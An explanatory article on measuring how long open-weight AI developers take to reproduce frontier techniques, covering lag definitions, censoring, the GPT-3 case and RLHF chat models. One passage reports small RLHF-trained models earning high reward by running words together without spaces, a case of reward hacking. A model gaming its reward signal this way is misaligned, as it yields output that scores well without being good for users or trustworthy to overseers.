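# How long open AI developers take to reproduce frontier techniques: measured lags from RLHF chat to deep-research agents

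## Frontier techniques, open models and why the interval between them is measured

In artificial intelligence, a reproduction lag is the time from the day a leading developer first publishes, announces or offers a technique to the day a publicly available system does the same thing. The leading developers, or frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private. Other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Meta in the United States, have released models that anyone can download and run. Many of the downloadable models' abilities appeared first in a frontier lab's product, and companies, governments and safety researchers want to know how long the copying takes.

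### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a given text. Picking a likely one, adding it to the text and running the program again produces sentences. The program uses a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model.

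Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the network a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts the next word badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

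Post-training supplies such habits. Developers may show the model examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). This takes a lot of human labour but only moderate computing, so a university group that could never pay for pretraining can post-train a base model that somebody else has released. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. More of what is new at the frontier therefore probably comes from post-training, the stage that outsiders can best afford to imitate.

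A model by itself only turns input into output. To complete tasks with it, developers wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Milan. The model writes a search query, and the scaffold sends it to a search engine, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the model writes a final answer. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, the product people use, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

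### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People can use a closed model only through its owner's product or programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as also providing the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces), a full account of the network's architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not require the training data or the training code, and most developers of open-weight models publish neither.

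A fully open model comes with weights, data and code, so others can repeat the training as well as run the model. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, came with all three, but its licence restricts some uses. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight only, though people often call such models open source.

A release can be open in most respects and still lack the part others need to reproduce it. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) graded the first open imitations of ChatGPT on 13 features, from code and data to licence and documentation. At most half of the projects had shared any data from the human-feedback step of training, the step that arguably set ChatGPT apart from earlier text generators.

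A closed product can also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which other researchers tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. The results differed by as much as 60% between the two dates. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can now run them alongside a later open model. A closed product may also contain a search engine, filters and hidden instructions as well as a model. Outsiders cannot tell which component produces a given ability, so anyone trying to reproduce it has to guess partly at what to build.

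### Seven techniques

A technique is a way of training or using a model. Seven of them have shaped AI products since 2022, and they reached users in roughly this order:

1. In chat based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.
2. With function calling, the model writes a request in a fixed format that other software can carry out, such as looking up an order in a shop's database.
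3. A long context window raises the amount of text that a model can take in at once, from a few pages to whole books.
4. Multimodal input means that the model accepts pictures, and in some cases sound or video, along with text.
5. In reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, the developer rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the model comes to write out long intermediate steps before it answers.
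6. With computer use, the model receives images of a screen and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes.
7. A deep-research agent searches the web for minutes at a time, reads many pages and writes a report with references.

Most of these techniques belong to post-training, to the scaffold or to both, so people can disagree about what counts as reproducing them. For example, a programmer could build a deep-research agent as a scaffold around a closed OpenAI model. Anyone could download and run the program, but no open model would have gained the ability. Whether that is a reproduction depends on the criterion, and there are at least five reasonable ones, from a working equivalent to the release of a full recipe.

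### Copying a technique and matching a score

A capability level, as distinct from a technique, is how well a model performs. Researchers usually express it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions.

Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but a model's score can rise without a matching rise in ability if the questions get into its training data. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe how the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for secondary-school students, replaced grade-school word problems once those problems no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

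Open developers copied ChatGPT's method within about half a year of its release in late 2022, but on one measure they took about another year to match its quality. By June 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues could find at least 15 open projects of comparable architecture and function, all from the previous six months. These were much weaker than ChatGPT. Cloutier and colleagues later ran models of that period on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge, and averaged the results on a scale where the best model of the era scored 100 on each test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from ChatGPT's first months, scored 75.7. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in mid-2023 and which they call the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9. No open model in their selection closed the gap until Llama-3.1-405B, which was released in July 2024 and scored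 86. They chose both the tests and the models in hindsight, and a different selection might well move that date.

Conversely, a model can come close to a score without its developer having repeated the training that first produced it. Developers usually do this by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives results for several of Alibaba's Qwen models after training on text from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. A student with 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On MATH, an easier collection of problems, even the smallest student reached 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. How closely a student appears to match its teacher therefore depends heavily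 on the student's size and on the test.

Distillation needs a teacher model, so it cannot by itself take a developer past the frontier. Epoch AI also doubts that it fully explains how followers build reasoning models, since a model that has to reason in many settings typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Followers can instead rebuild a technique from whatever its original developer has made public. A small academic team did something close to this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

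### Who uses the intervals, and for what

The lag is roughly how long a frontier lab's commercial advantage lasts. The lab pays for the research and hopes to charge for the result while nobody else offers it. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, report a fear that open models will stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price, turning AI models into a commodity and ruining the labs' profit margins.

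Labs also plan their security work around the interval. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models in the class of its Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had given the model to about 50 selected partners to find flaws in their software, and was adding roughly 150 more organisations. If the forecast is right, these organisations have 6 to 12 months to fix the flaws before many other companies have comparable models. The announcement gives no calculation for the forecast, so it is best read as an informed guess by a company judging its own lead.

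Governments want to know how long a limit on access will hold. The owner of a closed model can monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing the weights permanently ends this control, because people can remove the safeguards and share copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at that point, but argues that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints.

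Official bodies have started to measure the lag. AISI measures it for hacking ability, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures it across several subjects, including software engineering and mathematics. Their published estimates from 2026 range from about four to eight months. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled them in July 2026. Official testers can have much less time than this to assess a model before its weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was written before that release.

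*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of open release, warns against reading such a lag as the time that a government or a lab gains by withholding a model. The interval between two release dates differs both from the time a capable attacker needs to find an adequate substitute through any channel and from the time defenders need to obtain a model, use it legally and put protection in place. A long lag between releases helps little if attackers have another source or if defenders spend all of it waiting for access.

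Safety researchers treat the same interval as time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed danger, such as help for a novice who wants to attack a power grid, has to cover more people and machines every year and becomes more intrusive and less effective. She concludes that society should use the interval to strengthen its defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping utilities rework their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had reached a similar position in *Societal Adaptation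 to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that the growing number of developers makes it harder to control what gets built and how it spreads.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. One of her examples is a reason to time techniques separately from scores. Somebody might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The weights would already be on people's computers, so the only delay would be the time others took to learn and apply the technique.

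Anyone who relies on these intervals will want to know whether they have shortened since 2022, and how much the answer depends on what counts as a reproduction. A lab worried about its prices may care most about when an open model equals its own, while a hospital's security team may need to be ready when a crude version first works.

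## How to measure a reproduction lag

A reproduction lag is the time between a technique's introduction at the frontier and its open reproduction. A technique has several possible introduction dates, and several later events could count as its reproduction, so two careful people can get lags that differ by years.

### Defining the technique

The definition of a technique has to be narrow enough that someone can decide whether a candidate is a copy. "Software that chats" is too broad to define what ChatGPT introduced, since programs have held typed conversations since the 1960s. Broad definitions shorten the measured lag by admitting early, crude candidates. A very narrow definition, such as a model of the same size trained on the same data, can make the lag endless, because nobody may have a reason to build one.

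*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to build or obtain models like GPT-3, the text generator with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in May 2020. The study counts a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text one piece at a time, uses its whole network for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

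The threshold excluded GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, which fell just short at an estimated 9.3 × 10²² operations. Excluding it seems right, since it performed worse than GPT-3. But training compute is only a proxy for ability. Cottier calculates that a training method DeepMind published in March 2022 could have matched GPT-3 with a third of the compute, which is almost exactly the threshold. With a slightly better method, a model could have matched GPT-3 and still fallen below the threshold.

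### Choosing the start date

A reproduction lag can start at the frontier technique's publication, announcement or release, and these may be months apart. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI lists both dates in the data for its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, which put the average gap between the best of each at four months. Measuring from release instead of announcement can therefore shorten a lag by about as much as that average gap.

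A paper's publication is a sensible starting date when followers work from the written description. For a question about profits, general availability is better, because a lab earns little from an ability it has only demonstrated. That date also gives the shortest lag, which makes followers look faster. Counting from the announcement usually gives a longer lag, and rivals learn from the announcement that the technique is possible. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the computing power, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3, and were held back by not knowing how useful one would be.

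Counting from the end of training gives the closest measure of a lab's real technical lead, but labs seldom disclose that date. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. This gives only a latest possible date for the end of its training.

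A lag should start and end with the same kind of event. Lags measured from release to release are still biased if closed labs spend longer on safety testing than open developers do. The open developer can work on its copy during those extra months, before the measured lag begins, so it will appear faster than it was.

### Five criteria for a reproduction

Next comes the choice of what counts as a reproduction. Five criteria cover most of the reasons for asking:

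1. Working equivalent: anyone can run an open system that performs the function, whatever its quality and even if it calls a closed model.
2. Trained open weights: a developer has trained a downloadable model to have the ability itself.
3. Matched launch score: on a public test, an open-weight model reaches the score that the original had at its introduction.
4. Held-out match: an open-weight model reaches the original's level on a test whose questions were not available for training.
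5. Full recipe: the developer releases the weights, the training data and the code, so that others can repeat the training.

Counting any working equivalent as a reproduction tends to give short lags, because a programmer can sometimes build one in days by writing a scaffold around somebody else's model. This lag measures how fast an idea spreads, but shows very little about who can train what. The release of trained open weights is a better guide for anyone worried about misuse or about depending on a supplier, since no owner can switch the ability off. The open-weights criterion also ignores quality, so a clumsy first attempt counts as a reproduction.

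A matched launch score keeps the target at the original's score on its first day, even if the original later improves. This criterion favours developers who train with the public tests in mind, and it cannot be used if the original launched without a score. A held-out match removes much of that advantage, but it requires an independent tester to have run both models on unpublished questions. Such testers cover fewer models, so a match may go unnoticed for a while.

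The full recipe matters most to scientists, and for many techniques it may never be published. It can also appear long before any open model matches the original's score, for example when a university group publishes everything about a weak model.

Both score criteria also need a rule for near misses. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and its 2026 comparison counts a statistical tie as catching up. This standard is generous, because the open model only has to come out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled benchmark results. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average gap grew from four months to six. An earlier version, from October 2025, counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 points and GPT-4 scored 126.

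### Finding and dating the candidates

Once a criterion is chosen, the next step is to list every system that might meet it and find the earliest that does. Omitting a candidate can make the measured lag too long, but never too short. The list may be long, and nearly all of it may be irrelevant. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that charts the gap, tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which were better than every earlier open model.

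Dates should come from primary sources: the developer's announcement, the first version of the paper, or the history of the weights repository. Each should be the release date of the exact version that met the criterion. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and an improved R1 on 28 May. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the row for the improved version lists both dates. Using the January date would credit DeepSeek with the better score 128 days too early.

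On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, DeepSeek V3 reached the level of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus came out on 4 March 2024 and DeepSeek V3 on 26 December 2024, 297 days later. Dividing by 30.44, the average number of days in a month, gives a lag of 9.8 months, the widest gap on the web page's chart.

A lag is negative if an open project offers the technique before any leading developer does. Negative lags should stay in the results like any others.

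### Lags that are still running

Some techniques will still have no reproduction when data collection ends. Their lags are right-censored, meaning we know only that they exceed the time elapsed so far. If F is the date of the frontier introduction, R the date of the reproduction and C the last day of data collection, a completed lag is R − F, and a censored one is more than C − F.

Leaving out unfinished lags, which have no final length to average, makes recent years look too fast. Suppose that four new techniques appear on 1 January every year, and that open developers always take 6, 12, 18 and 24 months respectively to reproduce them. By 31 December 2026, they have reproduced all four techniques from 2024, with an average lag of 15 months. The 24-month lag from 2025 is a day short of finishing, so the finished lags from that year average 12 months. Only the 6-month lag has finished from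 2026. A chart of finished lags made that day would fall from 15 months to 12 to 6, although open developers have not become any faster.

Recording the missing lags as "more than 11 months" or "more than 23 months" at least shows the reader that they exist. One can also compare the share of each year's techniques that open developers reproduce within the same amount of time. In the invented example, that share is one in four within the first 11 months for all three years, so the false trend disappears. Finding out whether the real lags have shortened since 2022 requires a similar test.

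The same problem can arise with scores. For its October 2025 figure, Epoch AI drew one line for the best closed model over time and another for the best open one, and measured the time between them at every score both lines had reached. The published average of about three months therefore leaves out the scores that open models had not yet matched. If open models were taking longer to reach the newest scores, the average would not show it.

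### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Charting a finished lag by year requires choosing which year to put it under. If a technique from 2020 gets its first open copy in 2022, the two-year lag could go under either date. Using the year the technique came out shows how fast people copied what was new that year, but the results for recent years are incomplete. Using the year of reproduction means every lag on the chart is finished, but one very old technique can make a year look slow, and a technique that nobody ever copies is left out.

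There are similarly two ways to state how far open models are behind. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the closed frontier was where the best open model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the best open model will take to reach today's closed frontier. Only the backward-looking gap can be measured now, because the forward-looking gap depends on models that do not exist yet. The two would be equal if every level of capability took the same time to reproduce, but they differ when the closed frontier has just jumped ahead, or when open developers are speeding up or slowing down.

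For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI calculated the backward-looking gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. Under this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so a long wait for the next release counts. This improves on the October version, but the change of method could account for part of the rise from three months to four between the two reports.

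Scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag at its launch on 16 July 2026 by counting from both a weaker and a stronger closed model. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Progress comes in steps, so no closed model had exactly Kimi K3's score. The lag is 161 days (5.3 months) counting from the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a little too long, and 133 days (4.4 months) counting from the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, which is a little too short.

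Another method fits a smooth line to each side's best scores and measures the time between the lines. This gave 6.1 months, outside the range from the two neighbouring models. Scaling01 prefers this method because it is not biased towards long or short gaps, follows the longer-term trend and shows how fast the gap is changing. But Scaling01 concedes that it hides real breaks in the trend. If Kimi K3 was such a break, the fitted lines make it look further behind than it was.

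The target for the forward-looking gap was Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161. The trend line for Chinese models reached 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, gave gaps of 8.6 and 8.8 months. In the same week in July, one could therefore have defensibly said that open models were about five months behind or about nine to eleven. The larger numbers depend on a guess at the score of Mythos Preview and on the assumption that past trends continue.

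### A worked example: GPT-3

Cottier recorded several kinds of date for GPT-3, which show how much the choices matter. OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020. It sold access to the model through an API but did not release the weights.

Cottier distinguishes four "diffusion mechanisms" by which a model, dataset or idea can reach someone new. In open publication, the original developer releases it or lets others do so. In replication, someone trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture, and its performance must be within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, someone makes a relatively small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two groups arrive at the same result independently. Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part up to then.

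DeepMind was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3, through incremental research. The model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was also closed. Cottier gives the lag as 7 months, measured from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020. That is a good measure of how soon a rich rival could respond, but DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. Measuring from the end of training for both models gives about 14 months, if Cottier is right that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019.

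The first successful replication was Meta's OPT-175B on 2 May 2022, 704 days (23 months) after GPT-3's publication. On the 14 benchmarks for which both models had results, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, just within Cottier's 2% limit, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. With a 1% limit, he would have found no replication by the time he finished. Cottier also estimates that the GPT-3 paper could have been ready four months earlier, and that OpenAI held it back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Counted from that earlier date, the lag is about 27 months.

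| Event that stops the clock | Date | Time since GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| A better closed model finishes training (Gopher) | December 2020 | 7 months |
| DeepMind publishes the better closed model (Gopher) | December 2021 | about 18 months |
| A replica appears, with weights on approval (OPT-175B) | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Anyone can download a similar model (BLOOM) | July 2022 | about 25 months |
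| Anyone can download a clearly better model | none by 15 November 2022 | more than 29 months |

The last row is a right-censored lag. Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022 no model was both indisputably better than GPT-3 and immediately available for anyone to download. Cottier thought GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, was probably better than GPT-3, but its developers had to approve each request for the weights.

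Meta spent very little of the 23 months building OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. By Cottier's estimate, the project took 78 days from start to finished model, and another four months passed before publication. That leaves about 500 days before Meta began. Computing was the largest obstacle for most organisations, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train models of this size. Waiting lowered the cost. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due largely to Meta's newer chips. Published software for training large models also made the job easier.

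Few organisations were trying to replicate GPT-3. Cottier counted nine other GPT-3-like models that preceded OPT-175B, all from incremental research and none with widely available weights. Besides OPT-175B, the only clear attempt at replication was EleutherAI's, which did not get enough compute. A long lag can therefore mean that a technique is hard to copy, or that those who could copy it preferred to build something of their own.

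Many of Rethink Priorities' estimates are rough, and Cottier warns that some ranges span a factor of ten. But the publication dates are solid, and the range of lags, from 7 to more than 29 months, does not depend on the cost figures. These lags are a poor guide to those for later techniques because GPT-3 was new mainly in its scale. Reproducing it meant paying for pretraining, which developers copying most later techniques can avoid.

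### Common errors

People often mistake a demonstration for a release. The usual sign of a demonstration is an announcement with nothing to download, or weights dated later than the announcement. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 11 days before the date by which it planned to publish the weights. An 11-day difference hardly matters in a lag of two years, but it does in a lag of two months. A demonstration may also never lead to a release.

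Scores from a vendor's own launch page cause larger errors. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Opus 4.8 had come out 49 days earlier, so on this evidence the lag was seven weeks at most. By Epoch AI's index, it was more than four months. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested long context, hacking, biology or chemistry. Gaps like these are a warning sign, as are rivals' scores that the vendor obtained under different settings or copied from elsewhere.

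A precursor can be mistaken for a reproduction, especially in hindsight. In September 2019 the chip company Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training large text generators, which Meta later used to build OPT-175B. Megatron-LM was an ingredient for reproducing GPT-3, but nobody had yet used it to train a model of that size. Counting it as the open version of GPT-3 would give a misleading lag of minus eight months. Negative lags are sometimes real, but it is worth checking in each case whether the earlier system could do what the definition requires.

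Finally, weights that require approval to download are often counted as open weights. Meta AI released OPT-175B under a noncommercial licence and granted access to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry. It ranked the requests and listed links to an applicant's earlier publications among the things it looked for. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain the model this way. That is wide access for a scientific field, but a small company or a curious student could not just download the model, so OPT-175B does not meet the trained-open-weights criterion, which BLOOM met two months later.

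It is easy to mistake weights that require approval for open weights. Cottier's summary describes GLM-130B in one place as available for anyone to download and in another as requiring approval. The clearest sign of restricted access is an application form in place of a download link. If the developer later drops the form, the lag for trained open weights ends on that day.

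## Chat models trained with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a model that continues text into one that answers people. In early 2022, OpenAI described using RLHF to train models to follow general instructions, and later that year it used the method to build ChatGPT. Open developers had similar chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release, but needed about a year to make one that people liked as much.

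### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from its customers. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

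−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, and y₂ is the other. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%.

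In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scores the results. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. OpenAI's full version also rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on some standard tests.

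OpenAI had already used the penalty in an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for it. It encourages the model to keep trying varied answers, and it keeps those answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, since a high score outside that range may be meaningless. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found this problem even with the penalty in place. Two of their small models drifted far from the starting point and earned high rewards, partly by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred these summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

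RLHF made a large difference when it worked. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the procedure used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining.

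### InstructGPT or ChatGPT as the start

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and made it the default on its API. The models had been in beta for more than a year, although the earliest version had learned only from demonstrations. According to the announcement, the models on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one in the research. A post from the data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, explains that a later OpenAI model, davinci-002, had learned from demonstrations and highly scored samples, while its successor, davinci-003, was "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model". The technique was therefore announced in January 2022, but it is doubtful that OpenAI was already selling a model trained with all three steps.

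OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022.

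The two dates are 307 days apart. The main lags in this section start at ChatGPT's release because the technique is chat and the open versions are also releases.

### The open versions

| Open version | Date | Days after InstructGPT | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-13B | 30 March 2023 | 427 | 120 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 28 April 2023 | 456 | 149 |
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 520–550 | 213–243 |
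| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 11 December 2023 | 683 | 376 |
| Tülu 3 | late November 2024 | 1,028–1,038 | 721–731 |

Vicuna's lag of 120 days consists of 31 days from 30 November to the end of 2022 and 89 days in 2023. The ranges cover any day in July 2023 and roughly the last ten days of November 2024.

LMSYS, a group of researchers at Berkeley and several other universities, made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training at about $300. Vicuna is a working equivalent of ChatGPT but not a reproduction of RLHF, because the team collected no preference comparisons, trained no reward model and did no reinforcement learning.

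The lag could be shorter or longer than 120 days. Vicuna's developers had adapted the training code of Alpaca, an earlier chatbot from Stanford, so a looser definition of chat that included Alpaca would give a shorter lag. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* dates Vicuna's release to early April, a few days after the announcement, which would make the lag slightly longer.

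Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used all three steps to build StableVicuna. It fine-tuned Vicuna further, trained a reward model and then applied PPO, using public data instead of paying contractors. The largest sets of comparisons were 348,718 preferences on questions and instructions, published by Stanford, and 160,800 human labels from Anthropic, a frontier lab. Some of the example answers came from OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, StableVicuna did about as well on common benchmarks as earlier open chatbots, so there is little sign that the extra steps brought the gains OpenAI had seen.

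Stability AI called StableVicuna the first large open chatbot trained with RLHF. But people could download only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, and had to apply to Meta for LLaMA itself. StableVicuna therefore does not count as open under the rule that excluded OPT-175B, because getting the full weights required approval. Llama 2-Chat is a safer choice for the first open weights trained with RLHF. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) announced its release to the general public for research and commercial use, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Meta fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then ran several rounds of RLHF, collecting new comparisons as the model improved. Besides PPO, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and learns from the one with the highest reward.

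Touvron and colleagues also explain why good open chatbots had been slow to appear even though open base models already matched GPT-3. Fine-tuning a commercial chatbot could take a lot of computing and human labour, and companies often kept the details secret. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3* that as late as 20 November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on a popular leaderboard had released its post-training data.

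The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 with its weights, post-training data and code, along with intermediate versions and the tests used to choose between them. Its training combines demonstrations, preference data and a final stage that rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released, so outsiders can repeat the post-training but not the whole model. An earlier version, Tülu 2, was available by early December 2023. Lambert and colleagues describe it as fully open too, but simpler and outdated by the time Tülu 3 came out. If a simple recipe is enough, the lag for this criterion falls from two years to about one.

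### Testing Vicuna's "90% of ChatGPT quality"

Vicuna's launch page advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with a note at the asterisk calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS had asked ChatGPT and Vicuna 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Vicuna received 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

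These totals are a weak basis for a percentage. GPT-4 judged answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total ranged from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca, a larger difference than the 55 points between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 also scored weak answers generously, giving 513 of 800 points to plain LLaMA, which had no chat training. LMSYS itself warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

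Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training imitations of ChatGPT from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data. Much of it came from ShareGPT, so the largest imitations were built much like Vicuna. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

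Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The smaller LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10. More imitation data did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge or programming.

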